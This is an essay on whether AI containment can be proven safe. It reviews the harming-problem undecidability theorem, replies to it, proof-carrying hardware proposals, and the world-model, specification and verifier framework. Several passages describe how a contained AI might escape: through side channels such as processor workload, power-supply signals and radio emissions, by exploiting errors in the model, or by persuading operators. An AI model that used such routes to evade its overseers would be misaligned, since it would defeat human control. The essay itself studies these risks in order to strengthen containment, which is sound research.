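A safety case allows some chance of escape. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody could reduce that chance to zero, because total containment of a superintelligent AI would require a calculation that no computer can perform. Their theorem is weaker than the title suggests. Other researchers hope to prove AI systems safe down to the hardware and the laws of physics, but their programme depends on physical models that nobody has yet built.

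### The harming problem

Alfonseca and colleagues consider a program R that takes the state of the world as input D and acts on the world through its output. They call R containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that running R on D will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. The strategy relies on solving the harming problem, which is to compute a function Harm(R, D) that always finishes and correctly returns "true" or "false".

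The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a program, Contrary, that reads the text of any program and uses the algorithm to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the prediction is that it would stop, Contrary runs for ever. Otherwise, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the algorithm predicted, so the algorithm is wrong in that case.

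The theorem about harm follows by reduction:

1. Assume that Harm gives the right answer for every program and input.
2. Take any program T and any input I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then performs HarmHumans, an operation known to harm people.
4. T is pure calculation and harms nobody, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops.
5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T stops on I.

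In symbols,

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T stops on I

Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program on that input harms humans.

The argument does not depend on how harm is defined. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the same limit applies to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any such property that some programs have and others lack.

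### Predicting a program and confining it

The theorem is correct, but it concerns prediction, and an operator can confine a program without predicting what it will do. Step 4 of the proof relies on this. T is harmless whatever it computes because, as Alfonseca and colleagues put it, "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". They also require Harm to simulate R without affecting anything outside. They can assume this isolation in theory, but an engineer has to build it. The theorem does not show that the engineer must fail.

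The reason is Rice's condition that the property be nontrivial. If programs can perform HarmHumans, some will and others won't, and no algorithm can decide correctly for every program. If the machine offers no way to perform it, no program can, and the property is trivial. An isolation proof makes escape trivial in the same way, by showing that no program can do it. The seL4 information-flow theorem covers every program that a partition could run, including programs whose halting nobody can predict.

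An operator can also refuse any program that arrives without a valid proof of safety. If the proof checker and the specification are correct, this policy never lets a harmful program through, but Rice's theorem implies that it must refuse some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the best case is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but all of those errors can be unnecessary refusals. Under their definition, this is still a failure of containment, because the control strategy must allow every harmless program to run.

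*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, draws an analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Engineers likewise need results only about the particular program they are working on.

But choosing one program does not always help. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine and perform HarmHumans. If R runs any program it is given as input, no algorithm can decide which inputs lead to harm, even for this single R. CSER replies that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. That would exclude most of today's AI agents, which routinely write and run programs. It seems better to let the agent run any program and remove its access to the operations that could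 do harm.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, prove a similar impossibility result and then describe a design that avoids it. Let J(i, o) be a function that approves or rejects the output o for the input i, and let o⁺ be a substitute output that J always approves. The system returns

o if J approves it, and o⁺ otherwise

Every output then has J's approval, whichever model produced it. The design works only if the model finishes, so the system cuts it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly also needs a limit on the whole loop. The verified agent frameworks described earlier use a similar arrangement. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining J.

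Alfonseca and colleagues would probably answer that all these methods make the AI less useful. They accept that people could isolate an AI completely, for example in a Faraday cage, but say this might mean giving up its enormous potential benefits. They also object that formal verification works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. They think a superintelligence could not work under those restrictions on the problems people want it to help with, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change.

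This is a better argument than the theorem alone, because the harming problem does arise again when operators decide what to let out of the box. Suppose a boxed AI writes a program for managing an epidemic, and its operators want to know whether running the program outside will hurt anyone. They cannot learn this from a proof about the box. They can reject every program they cannot verify, but those may include the most useful ones.

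In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider also argues for a general limit, but defines complete control as full predictability of the AI's actions plus total adherence to safety requirements. This is much stronger than containment, since noninterference can hold for an AI whose next action nobody can guess.

### Finite machines

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with M bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ᴹ states. If it has not stopped after that many steps, it must have repeated a state and will run for ever, so its halting problem is solvable in principle. Melo and colleagues point out that this helps little. One megabit of memory allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, and checking them would require a far larger computer, whose own behaviour somebody would then have to check.

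Even very small machines can be hard to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss busy beavers, which are tiny Turing machines that do as much as possible before stopping. When they wrote, the best known machine with five states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved that they did. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a proof checked in Coq. People can therefore solve individual cases that no general method covers, though each larger size may need new ideas.

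### Proofs down to the hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful hardware should run only programs that come with a proof. Someone who wants an AI that never escapes would state that as a formal requirement and run only versions proven to meet it.

The basic component is proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s. Each program comes with its own proof, as in the formal confinement prototype. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one can be simple, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker that is only 300 lines long. Under their plan, an AI may write the program and the proof, but never the checker.

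They expect the finished program to be ordinary software, because neural networks are too messy to verify. Other AI tools would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as code. This is a large assumption, since proofs about even toy networks have taken a lot of work.

The hardware that checks the proofs must also resist attack. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest surrounding it with sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure. A formal contract would specify when the device must warn others and when it must erase its cryptographic keys. Several sensors would check one another, since an attacker might forge the signal from a single camera. The goal is to prove that the device detects every physically possible attack. Tegmark and Omohundro note that an attacker could trigger the erasure to disable the device.

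These sensors mainly detect people tampering with the device from outside, whereas containment means stopping the AI from sending information out. An AI could send a message by varying the processor's workload without tampering with the device, and erasing the keys would not recall the message. Sensors near the wall could cut the power when emissions exceeded a limit, but the specification would have to state that limit, and the proof would have to show that weaker signals were harmless.

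The underlying research problem, which Tegmark and Omohundro list among their challenges, is to bound the error engineers introduce when they treat a physical machine as if it were the computation it performs. For containment, that error includes the radio pulse that accompanies a write to memory.

They also argue that theirs is the only path to controllable AI. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models has a proof. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. One could list every state the machine can reach, and either the list would contain a forbidden state or the list itself would be a proof that none is reachable.

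With 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, though, nobody could write the list. A machine may be secure without any proof short enough for people or AI to find, or insecure in a way that no AI could discover. The argument is also about a model of the machine, so if the model leaves out radio emissions, an AI could use them even though the list is complete.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose team includes Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a broader family of approaches. Each has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can take the form

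P(the system violates S, according to W) ≤ δ

where W is the world model, S is the specification and δ is an acceptable risk. A conventional proof gives δ = 0.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that the framework is agnostic about boxing methods, but that the AI must not interact with the world directly, since the verifier has to approve any output. An AI that sends signals through the power supply bypasses the verifier. The framework can cover this case because it requires the world model to include every potential effect relevant to the specification. For containment, that means everything about the machine that an outsider could measure.

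The model may also have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect anyone to write an accurate, understandable model of a human being, so they suggest listing each person's possible behaviours and proving that the specification holds for all of them. If an operator can open the box, a complete list includes opening it, so this method meets the same obstacle as any other proof that includes the operator.

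Errors in the model reduce the value of a proof even when the proof is perfect. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose each step lasts one second and ε is one in a million. For a 30-day run, n is 2,592,000, and the formula guarantees containment with a probability of only 7.5 percent. To reach 99 percent, ε would have to be about four in a billion. Such a figure would be hard to justify for a model of a room, particularly if the AI is searching for the model's mistakes.

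The table shows what containment would require of each component and the closest existing work.

| Component | What containment would require | Closest work by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the machine | Every effect that an outsider could measure | The circuit description of Lau and colleagues, which omits emissions |
| Model of people | Everything an operator might do | Nothing that could support a proof |
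| Specification | A boundary, the permitted flows and a tolerance | 280 lines for that circuit |
| Verifier | A proof that holds for every AI inside | Proof tools such as Isabelle/HOL, Coq and Dafny |
| Tamper-sensing hardware | A proof that it detects every physical attack | Tamper-resistant chips and shielded devices, without such a proof |

Verification has advanced the most. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon write the proofs, and language models have since written them for the PocketFlow agent framework. The physical part of their programme is much less advanced. They mention Intel's SGX as an existing way to protect secrets in hardware, but the Foreshadow attack had already extracted SGX's own keys.

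### The missing model of the world

A proof establishes facts about symbols, but people want guarantees about physical events. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used an automated proof tool to check part of the computer design that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain design errors, but it could not show that the rover would land safely, or even that a transistor would not fail. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but none can prove that a car will never crash, because the software's model of the road is approximate.

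Biology is even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that provably refuse to make dangerous DNA. Proving this would require a model of how molecules cause disease. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares one such request to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell with a deliberately minimal set of genes. A human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells.

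Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. They add that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that writing those beliefs into a model at least lets others challenge them. Both replies are fair, but the resulting guarantee may be very weak.

Their other reply is less convincing. They argue that an AI is dangerous only if it can plan reliably in the real world, which would mean the world is predictable enough to model. But to escape, an AI needs to understand only one route, which it may find by experiment, whereas proving containment requires modelling every route. The dangerous AI could therefore exist long before an adequate model does.

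This asymmetry is the critics' strongest point against provable containment in particular. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. Bridge engineers achieved this with approximate models and safety margins, but a hostile AI, unlike wind or traffic, would look for whatever the engineers had overlooked.

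Critics of the larger plan can still support verified software. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk broadly favours using AI to produce such software, but does not think it can replace work on AI safety. The speaker also thinks that building only AI tools for this purpose, instead of generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive.

### Proofs as one layer

Some engineers who apply formal methods to AI security take a more modest position. They expect the errors that remain after proof to be in side channels and in mismatches between the specification and the world. They think a sufficiently capable AI could probably still escape a verified box, but that the box would be worth building because AI may become very good at writing proofs before it becomes capable enough to escape.

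Dalrymple and colleagues are closer to this position than the word "guaranteed" suggests. They recommend several layers of protection and a monitor that watches for signs that the world model is wrong. They would also authorise an AI only for limited periods, after which it would have to pass verification again to continue. Shorter periods reduce n in the formula above. They think that devices such as remote kill switches would be useful even if the most ambitious parts of the programme failed. Tegmark and Omohundro, by contrast, regard tests and other evidence as easy for an adversary to manipulate, and mathematical proof as the only information people can trust absolutely.

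Several layers of safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Two safeguards that share a weakness, such as a flaw in the same operating-system kernel, may fail together, and so may two operators who hear the same argument.

A proof is particularly useful here because it comes with a list of assumptions, so the operator can choose the other layers to address them. If a proof about a processor does not cover radio emissions, shielding closes that gap, but a second proof that also omits them does not.

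### Specifying a boundary instead of harm

Alfonseca and colleagues could prove their theorem without defining harm because they assumed an operation that causes it. A practical specification has to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure might agree with human judgement most of the time, but an AI that optimised for the measure could find cases where it differs from human judgement.

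Containment avoids most of this. A specification of the boundary does not have to cover what people value, whether a message is true or how a disease spreads. It may not even need a model of the outside. Dalrymple and colleagues give their highest rating for world models to specifications that hold in all possible worlds, and the processor theorem of Lau and colleagues has this form on the outward side, since it holds whatever is connected to the chip. Researchers have written such specifications in a few hundred lines, and nobody has come close to doing this for "no harm".

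The boundary must still exist in physical terms. A virtual machine has a clear edge in a model, but in reality its circuits share a power supply, and perhaps a memory chip, with whatever is on the other side. A physical version of noninterference could require that, for any two behaviours a and a′ of the AI with the same permitted outputs at the same times, and for every test m that an outsider could perform,

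|P(m detects a signal, given a) − P(m detects a signal, given a′)| ≤ ε

The condition has no terms for values or intentions, but whoever writes it has to decide where the outside begins, how sensitive the outsider's instruments are and how long each test may last. These are questions for physicists and engineers, who can answer some by measurement. No computer that is switched on could be shown to meet the condition with ε set to zero, though that would be the simplest choice.

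Two choices therefore still require judgements about harm. The first is which outputs to permit, because a permitted output can be harmful even if nothing else crosses the boundary. The second is the value of ε, because a safe value depends on the length of the shortest secret worth protecting.
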